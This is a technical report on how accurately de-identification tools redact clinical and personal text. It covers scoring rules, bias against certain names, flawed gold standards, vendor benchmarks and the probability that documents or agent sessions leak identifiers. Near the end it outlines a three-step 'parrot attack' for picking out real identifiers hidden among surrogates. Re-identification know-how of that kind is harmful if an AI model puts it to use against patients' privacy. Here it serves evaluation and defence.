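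Yang, Lyu and colleagues measured the same effect between two health systems in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (2019). They trained an NER model on i2b2 notes, which came from Massachusetts hospitals, and tested it on notes from the University of Florida. When they required exact boundaries, recall fell from 94% on the i2b2 notes to 83% on the Florida notes, and F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.86. A hospital relying on the original test would have expected the model to miss 6% of identifiers, but it missed 17%.

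Part of this loss was easy to recover. Giving the model information about word shapes and parts of speech, along with lists of places and of names, including the hospital's own, raised recall to 87%. Further training on 233 Florida notes brought it to 91% and accounted for about half of the total gain. Someone had to read those notes and mark every identifier, but that is a manageable job for a hospital. Even then, institutions, cities and streets remained the weakest of the common categories.

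The SHIELD study found a similar problem with hospital names. The small local model found 79% of them in Stanford's notes but only 39% in the i2b2 notes. It found 2% in a collection of radiology reports, but that figure is hard to interpret because Posada and colleagues matched "hospital" to a label in those reports that was actually for vendors.

Recall does drop on i2b2, but probably by less than the span scores suggest. When the team scored each token separately, recall for hospital names fell from 88% to 73%, so the model must have caught part of many names without covering the 80% needed for a span to count. Partial redaction may still be useless, though. If a redactor turns "St Brannoc's Eye Hospital" into "St Brannoc's [HOSPITAL]", readers can still tell which hospital it is.

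Posada and colleagues conclude that detection of dates, phone numbers and ID numbers transfers reliably between institutions. Their radiology results support this, with recall of at least 94% for all three, but on the i2b2 notes the small model found 85% of dates, 64% of ID numbers and only 56% of phone numbers. Radiology reports follow templates and put identifiers in predictable places, so results on them are poor predictors of performance on messier notes.

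Dictionary lookup, an older approach, can sometimes transfer better than a trained model. Burkin cites an experiment on the full set of nursing notes in which a model trained on i2b2 notes found 39% of the names, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A dictionary lookup will find "Lindgren" in any kind of sentence, but a model trained on well-formed discharge letters may miss it in "lindgren in to visit, pt settled".

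### Places, occupations and awkward numbers

Places are among the hardest identifiers to find in almost all of these studies. None of the four language models in the SHIELD study found more than 66% of locations other than hospitals. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 90% of the tokens in locations but only 66% of the spans, which suggests that it missed short locations, such as single town names, more often than long ones, such as full street addresses. A town name can occur anywhere in a sentence, unlike a street address, and it may also be a surname or an ordinary word.

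Hospital names are also hard to redact because most have several forms. In *Morpheus*, Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) tested a redactor for Greek medical text on 500 invented discharge notes with layouts copied from real ones. It removed 98.5% of direct identifiers, including every patient's full name and date of birth, but only 72.9% of hospital names. Most misses were fragments. Some letterheads gave only a hospital's short brand name, which the redactor did not recognise. In others, it removed the acronym but left some or all of the full name beside it.

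Experts disagree on how serious these misses are. Rorris and colleagues argue that HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule does not require removing the hospital's identity, while Palacios and colleagues count even a hospital's local abbreviation as an identifier. Either way, a reader can infer roughly where a patient lives from the hospital's name, which can be enough to identify someone with a rare disease.

Occupations get less attention, although they were the weakest or nearly the weakest category for every leading entry in the 2014 challenge, with F1 scores from about 0.4 to 0.69. They are hard to find because a note can describe a job in almost any words, such as "drives the school bus" or "retired from the bench". SHIELD does not score them, because it puts professions and organisations in an "other" category that its results leave out. A redactor could therefore score perfectly on SHIELD and still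 leave in the detail that a patient runs the only veterinary practice on an island.

Numbers are easy to find when they have their usual format and a label, and much harder to find otherwise. Yogarajan and colleagues give examples from the challenges in which an identifier runs into the next word, such as the date in "09/14/2067CPT" and the town in "Hancevillewith". A program that splits text at spaces would treat each of these as one unfamiliar word. Some teams added rules to separate such words before looking for identifiers, but each rule handles only the kinds of error its author has seen.

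The Greek system had a second check that searched the redacted text for anything that still looked like an identifier, such as a phone number, an address or a postcode. It correctly flagged two phone numbers belonging to patients' relatives. It missed two postcodes that stood alone between commas, because its rule required a label or a town name nearby. It also missed three street addresses under a label that its rules did not include. The redactor had missed them for the same reason, since both used the same street-address rule. The second check also missed the surviving hospital names, because they have no format that a pattern can test.

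### People whose names survive more often

A redactor can find 95% of names overall and still miss some people's names much more often than others'. Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *In the Name of Fairness* by filling the places where names went in 100 real discharge records with names from 16 sets, which varied by gender, race, popularity and the decade when the names were common. This gave 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. Because every set went into the same 100 records, differences in recall between sets had to come from the names and how they fitted the text.

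The researchers ran nine tools on the notes, including services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Overall recall ranged from 63% for spaCy, which Presidio uses by default to find names, to 97% for flair, another general named-entity recognition library. Eight of the nine tools had statistically significant gaps between racial groups. All three commercial services did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones.

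Rarity does not explain the gap. Averaged over the nine tools, recall was higher for White first names that appeared only five times in US birth records for the 2000s than for much more common Asian names. A model can guess that an unfamiliar word is a name if the word resembles names in its training data, and a rare White name such as "Leslee" probably resembles more of those names than an Asian name does.

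NeuroNER, a model trained on the i2b2 notes from 2014, had the widest racial gap. It found 94% of names overall, but its recall for the four racial groups differed from their combined average by a mean of 4.5 points, and it did particularly badly on Asian names. If only Asian names fell below the average, their recall would have to be nine points below it. Philter was the only tool with no measurable racial gap, but it missed about a fifth of all names, and more than three-quarters of its removals were wrong.

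Names that are also English words were the hardest to find. "An Dizon" and "An Son" had the lowest recall, and "Cleveland Spikes" had the fifth lowest. To see whether such names accounted for the racial gaps, Xiao and colleagues compared recall on first names that are also ordinary words or place names, such as "Faith" and "Cliff" for White people, "Prince" and "Kenya" for Black people, and "Long" and "Young" for Asian people. Recall still differed by race, and the groups stayed in much the same order for most tools, so double meanings don't explain the racial gaps.

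Most tools also found a name more easily when it matched the gender suggested by the text, such as a typically male name after "Mr" or a typically female one after "daughter". They are therefore more likely to miss the names of transgender and non-binary patients, whose notes more often combine a name with a title or pronoun typical of another gender. Recall was lower for everyone in long notes and in notes that mentioned many people. Two of the hardest notes contained long lists of past injections, with names scattered among them and no surrounding sentences to provide context.

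Training on a wider range of names can reduce these misses. Xiao and colleagues gave spaCy further training on clinical notes containing varied names, and its recall rose from 62% to 95%. When they used the same kind of notes with only popular names, recall reached 74% and the racial gap more than tripled. For NeuroNER, further training with popular names lowered recall from 95% to 87%, while varied names raised it to 98% and cut the racial gap by more than half. A hospital that inserts fake names into its training notes without making sure they are varied could therefore make its redactor worse for the patients whose names it already misses most often.

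A newer study extends the test to addresses, phone numbers and other details. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained several models on English discharge summaries with US-style identifiers. They then swapped in identifiers typical of speakers of five other languages and left the rest of each note in English. With US identifiers, a model called BERT had found 99% of the sensitive tokens. With the others, it missed between 17% and 25%:

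| Model | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on US identifiers | 80% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| Presidio | 94% | 90% | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, following a prompt | 96% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| BERT, trained on other languages' identifiers but not this one's | 99% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The large language model, Llama, performed well without special training, but it removed too much ordinary text. It processed about 10 words a second, compared with 2,000 for BERT on the same hardware. Presidio's figures cover only the types of identifier it is designed to detect, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

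The last row of the table is encouraging because the model was tested on identifiers from a language left out of its training. Training on several other kinds was enough to make it less dependent on US names and formats. However, all the identifiers in training and testing came from one program, Faker, which has few for some languages. Real patients' names and addresses vary more, so recall of almost 100% is probably too optimistic for real notes.

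Xiao and colleagues found small gaps between men's and women's names for most tools, and where there was a gap, tools missed men's names more often. Zambare and colleagues found almost no difference, except with one family of models on French names. In both studies, gender mattered much less than where a name came from.

Searching each note for the names in the patient's own record should find An Son as reliably as Emily Smith, because the search does not depend on what a model has learned about names.

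## Why a published accuracy figure can mislead

A redactor's recall is measured against annotations, so it is only as reliable as they are. If the annotators overlooked a name, leaving it in doesn't lower the redactor's score, and removing it counts as a mistake. The score also depends on which documents the testers chose, how much of a name must be deleted before it counts as removed, and whether deleting a drug's name counts the same as deleting "the".

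### Identifiers missing from the gold standard

Palacios and colleagues compared eight language models with older tools on their 100 notes about children with cancer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. Stanford TiDE, a hospital redactor that combines named-entity recognition, patterns and a lookup of each patient's known details, had 75.9% recall.

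TiDE ran without the lookup because the language models had no list of patients' details either. This made the comparison more even but understated how well TiDE would perform for a hospital using it. The team also tested TiDE on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, originally compiled for use with TiDE, and it had the highest recall of any system, 97.6% without the lookup and 97.1% with it. The lookup had little left to find in those notes, so this result doesn't show what it would have added on the cancer notes. But the 20-point lead over TiDE on the cancer notes disappeared on the neurology notes.

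Of the 211 spans Sonnet missed in the cancer notes, 61 were identifiers specific to the hospital: 38 abbreviations such as "TCH", 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. The model's instructions listed HIPAA's 18 categories but did not mention local shorthand. When the team added instructions that named the hospital's abbreviations and buildings, along with two kinds of staff detail, the model caught 48 of the 61. Overall recall rose only from 95.8% to 97.5%, averaged over five runs, because 72% of all spans were dates. Precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. The team wrote the new instructions after studying the model's mistakes on these same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller on notes they had not seen.

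Some of the apparent loss of precision came from omissions in the gold standard. The language models removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring program counted each one as an unnecessary removal. An expert reviewed 49 of these in context, including operating-room codes and "Mark Wallace Tower", and judged them all to be genuine identifiers. If all 414 were genuine, the annotators would have missed about 7% of the identifiers in the notes. This estimate is rough because the 49 were not a random sample but came from the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most.

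The 49 cases involved 22 different terms. The team marked every occurrence of each in the ten notes, which added 227 spans to the original 1,531. With the original instructions, Sonnet's recall on these notes was 97.2% against the old list and 84.7% against the corrected one. With the instructions that named local identifiers, it was 98.0% against the corrected list. A hospital relying on the old list would have chosen the original instructions, which had the best F1, without knowing that they left most of its local shorthand in the text.

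Palacios and colleagues warn against applying the 84.7% to the whole collection. The ten notes contain unusually many local identifiers, and the team added only the 22 terms, so other omissions remain. The terms also came from the language models' output, so those models get credit for identifiers they had proposed themselves. An informal check of the removals still scored as unnecessary found more apparent omissions, such as unmarked dates of follow-up appointments.

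OpenAI had a similar experience when it tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of invented text. Many of the tool's apparent errors turned out to be faults in the collection's labels, so OpenAI published scores for both the original and corrected labels. F1 was 96% on the original labels and 97.43% on the corrected ones, according to a comment on Hugging Face. Checks that start from disagreements between a tool and the annotators cannot find identifiers that both missed, so even a corrected score may be too high.

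Annotators often overlook identifiers. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, had two clinicians independently mark the identifiers in each of 3,650 records from Oxford's hospitals. Every disagreement came from a word that one of them had overlooked, and once someone pointed it out, they agreed that it was an identifier. Even the most senior clinician missed 3.3% of the words that colleagues marked.

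Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, measured how far a score moves when only the gold standard changes. They used a commercial benchmark of customer-service texts in six languages, which two annotators had labelled separately. An expert later labelled 2,628 of the texts from scratch and disagreed with the benchmark's gold standard on 22% of them. The researchers then scored each annotator's labels as if a redactor had produced them. Switching from the benchmark's gold standard to the expert's lowered the first annotator's F1 from 91.6% to 86.7% and the second's by 2 points.

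The first annotator's score fell more because of a default setting in the benchmark's software. When the two annotators disagreed and nobody settled the matter, the software almost always kept the first one's version, so the first annotator was partly scored against their own work. Something similar could happen wherever software drafts the gold standard, as a language model did for the SHIELD test set. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored only human labels, so it is uncertain how much an automated redactor's score would change.

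A faulty gold standard can also make tools look worse than they are. Eight published systems all had an F1 below 0.14 on PIIBench, a collection merged from ten datasets. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) reports that the labels from one of those datasets were misread when the collection was originally prepared.

### Test text that is too easy

Yashwant and colleagues tested four redactor designs on 100 invented résumés, each with nine sensitive values. The three designs that used an NER model removed all 900 values. The fourth, which relied on patterns and a search for the applicant's own name, removed 800, or 88.9%. The 100 values it missed were the names of the applicants' references, one on each résumé.

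A program assembled the résumés from ten first names, ten last names, five reference names and three combinations of city, state and ZIP code, all in one layout. Every design received the applicant's name in advance, and the phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses followed standard formats. Only the reference's name required an NER model, and all three successful designs used the same one, from spaCy. Their perfect scores therefore depend on one model recognising five names. Each name appeared about 20 times in the same position, and this repetition does little to make the test harder. A model that missed one name in five would still find all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

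The 88.9% also follows from the résumés' layout, since the patterns removed eight of the nine values on each one. If each résumé had listed three references with a phone number for each, the same patterns would have removed 10 of 13 values, or 77%.

All four designs kept the 600 skills, employers and other job details that the test required them to keep, helped by the team's list of exceptions, which protected "pallet jack". Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge that the 100% applies only to these résumés, and expect every design to miss some details in real text. Their study is better evidence about speed. The fastest design with an NER model took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, while a typical call to a language model takes roughly nine seconds. Speed is therefore a poor reason to rely on patterns alone.

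Real documents can also be unusually easy. In the Oxford study, a version of GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.949 on general histopathology reports, which follow a template and label their identifiers consistently. Its F1 was 0.672 on free-text reports of bone and joint X-rays.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found similar variation when testing that tool on 32 benchmarks. The tool's F1 was 0.855 on one collection of invented personal data, 0.596 on English customer-support text and 0.464 on invented medical text. F1 can also fall as documents get longer. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, found drops of 5% to 25% for three tools on clinical documents. The invented résumés averaged 523 characters, while the median cancer note in Houston had 6,504.

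### How much of a detail has to be removed

Suppose a redactor turns the first line below into the second:

```
Amara Okonkwo saw Dr Patel. She lives at 14 Harbour Lane, Skerrow. Phone 555 0142.
[PERSON_1] saw [PERSON_2]. She lives at [ADDRESS_1], Skerrow. Phone 555 0142.
```

The annotators marked four spans, with 50 characters between them: "Amara Okonkwo" (13), "Patel" (5), "14 Harbour Lane, Skerrow" (24) and "555 0142" (8). The redactor removed the patient's name exactly. It removed "Dr" along with "Patel", left the village in the address, and missed the phone number. Its recall depends on the matching rule:

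| Rule | What counts as found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The removed text starts and ends where the annotators' span does | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| 80% coverage, as in SHIELD | The redactor removed at least 80% of the span's characters | 2 of 4 = 50% |
| Character match | Each character counts separately | 33 of 50 = 66% |
| Any overlap, as in Burkin's comparison | The redactor removed any part of the span | 3 of 4 = 75% |

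Precision varies even more. Only one of the redactor's three removals is an exact match, which gives 33%, but all three overlap a real span, which gives 100%.

Exact matching penalizes the redaction of "Dr Patel", even though removing the title as well does no harm to privacy. Overlap matching gives too much credit for the partly redacted address, because the name of a small village may be enough to find someone. Character matching gives the address almost five times the weight of "Patel" only because it is longer. For someone deciding whether to send the text to a provider, the most useful result is the list of what survived, which here is a village and a working phone number.

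The choice of scoring rule also affects comparisons between tools. Aghakasiri and colleagues tested redactors on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a US hospital database, with invented identifiers in place of the originals. When they counted a sensitive token as removed if any part of it had changed, a combination of Presidio and the clinical NER model ClinicalBERT had 94% recall, as did the language model Llama 3.3. When the whole token had to be removed, Llama still had 94%, but the combination dropped to 78% because it often left fragments behind.

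Some studies score different tools by different rules. Uppala required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter but gave a competing multilingual NER model credit for any overlap. Despite the easier test, the competing model scored lower on every personal-data benchmark where both had results. If it had scored higher, the comparison would have been hard to interpret.

A scoring rule may also fail to measure what its name suggests. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that their benchmark's scoring program gave identical exact and "partial match" scores in all 24 sets of results. The program located each detected span by searching for its exact text, so it could hardly ever record a partial match, and readers could not have discovered this from the published scores.

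Palacios and colleagues searched the redacted text for sensitive strings that had survived, which avoids the question of span boundaries but can still produce a misleading score. If a redactor removes the name of a patient called May but correctly leaves the month in "next May", the search can still find "May" and record a miss. The team also acknowledges that its scoring may give credit for removing "Children's Hospital" from "Texas Children's Hospital", even though the remaining "Texas" is a strong hint.

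### Errors that F1 counts alike

F1 is calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Swapping the two leaves the result unchanged, so a missed patient name and an unnecessary removal can cost a redactor about the same. In Uppala's tests, Privacy Filter had almost the same F1 on two collections but missed far more on one of them:

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
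| Nemotron, general personal data | 46% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gretel, English financial documents | 64% | 49% | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The tool missed 30% of the sensitive spans in the first collection and 51% in the second. F2 is a version of the F-score that gives recall more weight than precision, and the F2 scores calculated here from Uppala's figures clearly separate the two results. Palacios and colleagues also calculated F2 for their systems, but it barely changed the ranking.

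Neither measure distinguishes between removing an unimportant word and removing a diagnosis. To find out how often redactors remove something that matters, Aghakasiri and colleagues tested three tools on the MIMIC-III summaries and on 204 real letters referring patients to rheumatologists. For each tool, they sampled 500 tokens that it had wrongly removed or changed. A computer scientist and a physician decided which of these changes affected clinical information, such as the loss of a drug dose or of the word "stop" from "stop smoking". Physicians then rated a change as high-impact if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

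| Text | Tool | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | High-impact, out of 500 | Estimated high-impact changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 22 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 1.6 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 12.1 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 3.6 |
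| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 9.8 |

Aghakasiri and colleagues write that 70–80% of false positives, meaning wrongly removed text, caused changes that doctors considered high-impact, but their counts do not support this. High-impact changes made up 68–87% of the clinically relevant changes. They made up 2–13% of all wrongly removed tokens in the referral letters and 39–77% in the discharge summaries.

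The last column of the table shows each high-impact share multiplied by the total number of tokens the tool wrongly removed, then divided by the number of documents. On the letters, Llama had the highest share of harmful errors but made only about 2,400 errors in total, compared with 18,000 to 30,000 for the other two. By this estimate, it did the least clinical damage per letter. The estimates for the letters are rough, because two of them are based on only 10 and 15 high-impact changes. Still, an agent reading a discharge summary redacted by Deidentify would probably be missing about a dozen details that could affect the patient's care.

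Many of the errors in the letters come from the study's definition of what is sensitive. The team chose to keep details of doctors and clinics, but several of the tools are designed to remove all names. Those details made up almost two-thirds of the sampled errors for the two tools other than Llama. When the team counted them as sensitive on a subset of 100 letters, ClinicalBERT's precision was 49%, compared with 20% on the full set under the original definition. Here too, the gold standard was incomplete, because 23 of the 500 supposed errors sampled for Llama were patient identifiers that the people preparing the letters had missed.

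Physicians cannot review every redacted document, so Aghakasiri and colleagues also looked for an automatic measure of clinical damage. An existing method predicts diagnosis codes from the text before and after redaction and compares them. Its results barely correlated with human judgements on the discharge summaries (0.04, where 1 would be perfect) and correlated negatively on the letters. Asking a language model whether each short passage had lost clinical information worked better, with correlations of 0.40 on the summaries and 0.78 on the letters. But on summaries redacted by Llama, only about one in ten of this method's warnings was correct. It may help a hospital decide which redacted notes to check by hand, but it is not accurate enough to replace those checks.

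Redactors that rewrite text can also add things, and recall doesn't measure additions. In the Oxford tests, a small Google model, Gemma 7B, removed about 90% of identifying words but invented material in every output that the researchers examined. In one case it added an injury from a month earlier. The model would have seemed usable from its recall alone, but its 2% precision was a clear sign of a problem. The researchers found no such inventions in the samples they checked from the larger GPT models.

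### Vendors' own comparisons

When companies that sell redactors compare them with rival products, they choose the test documents, the matching rules and the rivals' settings, and their own products tend to come first. John Snow Labs' *Clinical de-identification benchmarks 2026* (2026) ranks the company's own software top with an F1 of 0.96, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.91 and GPT-5.5 at 0.89. It reports an F1 of 0.55 for Privacy Filter on a private collection of clinical notes. The company says it has published the labels and scoring code for the comparison with the Claude and GPT models, which makes that result easier to check.

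John Snow Labs ran another comparison on 100 notes from the i2b2 collection, in which its own system scored 0.969 and Amazon's service scored 0.959. That one-point lead is smaller than the 2- and 5-point shifts that Kulshreshtha and colleagues produced by changing only the gold standard. John Snow Labs also refers to a "95% regulatory-grade threshold", but HHS has never set one.

Researchers presenting a new tool may favour it in similar ways. *ASIRF* (2026) compares its own redaction framework with Privacy Filter on eight datasets, five of them synthetic. Two of the synthetic datasets use invented terminology and concern fictional institutions, including an "Interstellar Immigration Bureau". These two reasonably test how well a tool handles unfamiliar material, but they put Privacy Filter at a disadvantage because its eight categories are fixed, and they are a poor guide to its accuracy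 on ordinary support tickets.

Outside researchers can reduce this bias, though they often depend on vendors for access. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service came first in the Oxford study, with an F1 of 0.939. Microsoft had provided the service and a $1,000 computing grant, but Kuo and colleagues state that the company had no say in the design or analysis.

OpenAI advises organisations to test Privacy Filter on their own kind of text, against their own policy on what to remove, before relying on it. John Snow Labs gives similar advice, and also recommends reporting recall separately for each type of identifier and counting a partly removed name as a miss.

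## From missed details to leaking documents and sessions

Recall measures the share of sensitive spans that redaction catches, but a single missed name can identify the person a whole note is about. A patient's risk therefore depends on the chance that anything identifying is left in the note. For an agent, the risk depends on the chance that anything sensitive is left in all the text it reads during a session (one run of a task from start to finish).

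### From spans to documents

If a redactor finds each sensitive span independently with probability r (its recall), it removes all n spans in a document with probability rⁿ and leaves at least one with probability 1 − rⁿ.

The children's cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues used had about 55 sensitive spans each, excluding three notes with nothing to remove. At the best model's 96% recall, 89% of such notes would still contain something sensitive, because the chance of catching all 55 spans is only 0.96⁵⁵, or about 0.11. The table also covers a session in which an agent reads 20 of these notes, or 1,100 spans.

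| Recall | Average misses per note | Notes with at least one miss | 20-note sessions with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.2 | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 0.55 | 42% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.055 | 5% | 67% |
| 99.98% | 0.011 | 1% | 20% |
| 99.999% | 0.00055 | 0.05% | 1% |

Keeping the figure for single notes to 1% requires about 99.98% recall, or one miss in every 5,500 spans. Keeping it to 1% for the session requires 99.999%, or one miss in 110,000. Few scores in the previous two sections reach even 99.9%, and those that do come from tests with computer-generated identifiers.

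The number of sensitive spans in a document matters as much as recall. The fullest version of Burkin's toolkit missed 10 spans in 1,307 nursing notes, so at least 99% of the notes had no misses. These notes averaged fewer than one sensitive span each. The discharge summaries averaged about 59, and the same software missed 1,371 spans in 494 summaries, or 2.8 per summary. Burkin did not report how many summaries contained a miss, but the formula predicts 94%. Lower recall explains only part of the difference. Even at the 98.9% recall the software achieved on the nursing notes, the formula predicts a miss in almost half of the summaries.

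Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) counted leaking documents directly in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*. They ran a rule-based redactor on notes from a 2006 i2b2 challenge, an earlier round of the competitions described above. The redactor found 80% of the direct identifiers overall, but it found every direct identifier in a document only 19% of the time.

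### Why misses cluster

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they usually are not. A redactor that fails to recognise an unusual surname in one sentence will often miss it again in the next. When repeated misses fall in the same document, fewer documents leak than the formula predicts. In 100 notes of 55 spans each, a redactor with 99% recall would miss 55 spans. If those misses were independent, about 42 notes would leak. If they were instead 11 names, each missed five times in a single note, at most 11 notes would leak.

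Counts from real notes show this effect. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, tested a redactor for Dutch medical text on 980 reports containing 4,899 sensitive spans. It missed about 1.7% of the spans, or roughly 80. If the misses had been independent, almost 80 reports would have leaked, but only 50 did. Scaiano and colleagues found that at least two quasi-identifiers survived in 37% of documents, compared with the 47% predicted by assuming independence.

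Uneven document lengths also reduce the number of documents that leak, because many of the misses fall in the longest ones. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, simulated random misses in hospital notes from Alabama. The notes averaged 389 critical identifiers each, such as patients' names and record numbers, but ranged from 2 to 2,545. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a 32% chance of a leak for a note with the average number of identifiers, while 27% of notes leaked in the simulation.

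Misses that repeat across documents can instead make more documents leak than the formula predicts. Suppose every note contains the abbreviation "TCH" once among its 55 spans, and the redactor always misses it but finds everything else. With its recall of 98.2%, the formula predicts leaks in 64% of notes, but all of them leak. Such failures are common with local shorthand, though adding one term to a list can fix them everywhere.

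Both patterns matter for an agent that compiles one patient's history. The redactor may remove the patient's name from all 20 notes if it recognises the name reliably, but may miss it in most of them if it doesn't. The average leak rate over all patients could look acceptable even if almost every session about a patient named An Son, one of the hardest names to detect in the study of names, leaked.

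A redactor can prevent some repeated misses by removing every occurrence of a name it has found once, as DeidSharp does. In *Your Most Valuable Data is Trapped in Text*, El Emam and Hou recommend counting each distinct value once per document, and counting it as found only if the redactor removed every occurrence. If a redactor removes two of three mentions of "Ana Liu", ordinary recall for that name is 67%, but recall by their measure is zero.

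### Weighing misses by harm

The calculations so far treat all misses as equally harmful. Posada and colleagues published recall figures for each category, which allow a rough correction. The figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 600 sensitive spans across their 1,381 notes, which averaged seven such spans each. Only about 130 of the missed spans were patients' names, ID numbers, phone numbers, or web and email addresses. If misses were independent, about 35% of the notes would still contain something sensitive, but only about 9% would contain one of those direct identifiers.

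At a rate of 9% per note, an agent that read 20 such notes would see at least one surviving direct identifier in about 85% of sessions. Some of these identifiers would belong to staff or the hospital, so the 85% figure somewhat overstates the risk to patients.

In estimating risk, Scaiano and colleagues assume that one surviving direct identifier is enough to identify a patient, but that at least two quasi-identifiers must survive in the same document to identify one. Suppose a note contains ten quasi-identifiers and the redactor independently misses each with a probability of 5%. The chance that at least one survives is 40%, but the chance that two or more survive is 9%.

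For direct identifiers, they combine the different types in one formula:

1 − (1 − w₁(1 − r₁)) × (1 − w₂(1 − r₂)) × …

Here w is the share of documents that contain a type of identifier, and r is the share of those documents in which the redactor removes every instance. If every note contains a name, and the redactor removes every name from 95% of notes, the first bracket is 0.95. If 30% of notes contain a phone number, and the redactor removes every phone number from 90% of those notes, the second bracket is 0.97. The chance that a note leaks a name or a phone number is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%. Because each type has its own term, removing thousands of easy dates does not offset poor results on names.

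These rules are deliberately strict about direct identifiers, even though a surviving "James" would rarely identify anyone. They are looser about quasi-identifiers, but a single surviving village name could identify a patient with a rare disease.

### How much text to check

If a site checks 500 spans and finds no misses, its redactor's miss rate is probably below 0.6%, but not necessarily zero. This bound comes from the rule of three. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing n spans in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence. Burkin applied the rule to the 100 blanks that had all turned out to stand for names, and concluded that up to 3% of the remaining blanks might stand for something else.

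To support a claim of 99.9% recall, a site would therefore have to check about 3,000 spans and find no misses. One miss would raise the total needed to about 4,700 spans, and two would raise it to about 6,300. Checking 3,000 spans would take about 55 notes like those from Houston, or about 4,400 notes as sparse as Burkin's nursing notes.

Clustering raises these numbers, because ten mentions of one name test the redactor less thoroughly than ten different names. Burkin allowed for this by resampling whole patients instead of single spans. For Privacy Filter's recall on the nursing notes, this gave a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 39%. Treating all 889 spans as independent would have given an interval half as wide, about 30% to 36%. The 889 spans therefore measured recall only about as precisely as 210 independent spans would have.

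A site can avoid much of this problem by checking whole documents. If reviewers find nothing sensitive in 300 redacted notes, chosen at random from different patients, then probably fewer than 1% of notes leak, however the misses cluster within them. Likewise, if 60 randomly chosen agent sessions are clean, probably no more than 5% of sessions leak. Both estimates depend on the reviewers finding what the redactor missed. Even experienced reviewers overlook some identifiers, so at least two people should read each document independently.

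### Hiding missed identifiers among fake ones

All of these calculations treat a missed identifier as exposed. With placeholders that is reasonable, because any name still in the text must be real. Suppose a redactor finds the surname in "Tomasz Lindgren" but misses the first name. The first line below shows the result with a placeholder, and the second with a surrogate, a realistic fake:

```
Lives with her brother, Tomasz [PERSON_2].
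Lives with her brother, Tomasz Whitby.
```

In the second version, a reader cannot easily tell that "Tomasz" is real and "Whitby" is not. Researchers call this approach hiding in plain sight.

In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) tested whether realistic surrogates can hide the identifiers a redactor misses. An automated redactor processed 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes, and surrogates replaced the identifiers it found. Two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist then tried to pick out the real identifiers that remained, and about 90% stayed hidden. Carrell and colleagues calculated that a redactor with 94–98% recall could therefore have an effective recall above 99%. For example, if it misses 2% of identifiers and readers recognise a tenth of those, only 0.2% are exposed. The researchers called for larger tests before anyone relied on this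 method.

Later results with human readers have varied. Osborne and colleagues cite 2020 work by Carrell's group as showing that about 70% of missed identifiers stayed hidden. Builtjes and colleagues gave five readers 100 redacted Dutch reports containing 1,039 surrogates and 21 real identifiers that a person might plausibly spot. No reader found more than three of the 21, and together they found five. Each reader also wrongly flagged 24 to 55 passages, and none did significantly better than chance. These results are imprecise because there were only 21 leaks to find. The best reader's detection rate was 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 36%.

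A stronger attack uses software. Osborne and colleagues call it a parrot attack, because the attacker imitates the organisation's own redactor. In one test, the attacker had 800 redacted outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, without knowing which were real.
2. The attacker trained a detector on those notes.
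3. The attacker ran the detector on the other half and reviewed by hand any identifiers it failed to mark.

The attack works because surrogates appear only where the original redactor detected an identifier, so they tend to be in contexts where detection is easy. The real identifiers that remain are in contexts where detection is harder, so a similar detector is likely to miss them too. The attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 leaked identifiers (68%), but also mistook 191 surrogates for real ones.

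The protection therefore depends heavily on who is reading. For notes with 55 spans and a redactor with 98% recall, the results above give these estimates, again assuming independent misses:

| What the attacker sees and does | Missed identifiers recognised | Notes with at least one recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Reads notes with placeholders | 100% | 67% |
| Reads notes with surrogates, as in the 2013 test | 10% | 10% |
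| Reads notes with surrogates, as in the 2020 work | 30% | 28% |
| Runs a parrot attack on notes with surrogates | 68% | 53% |

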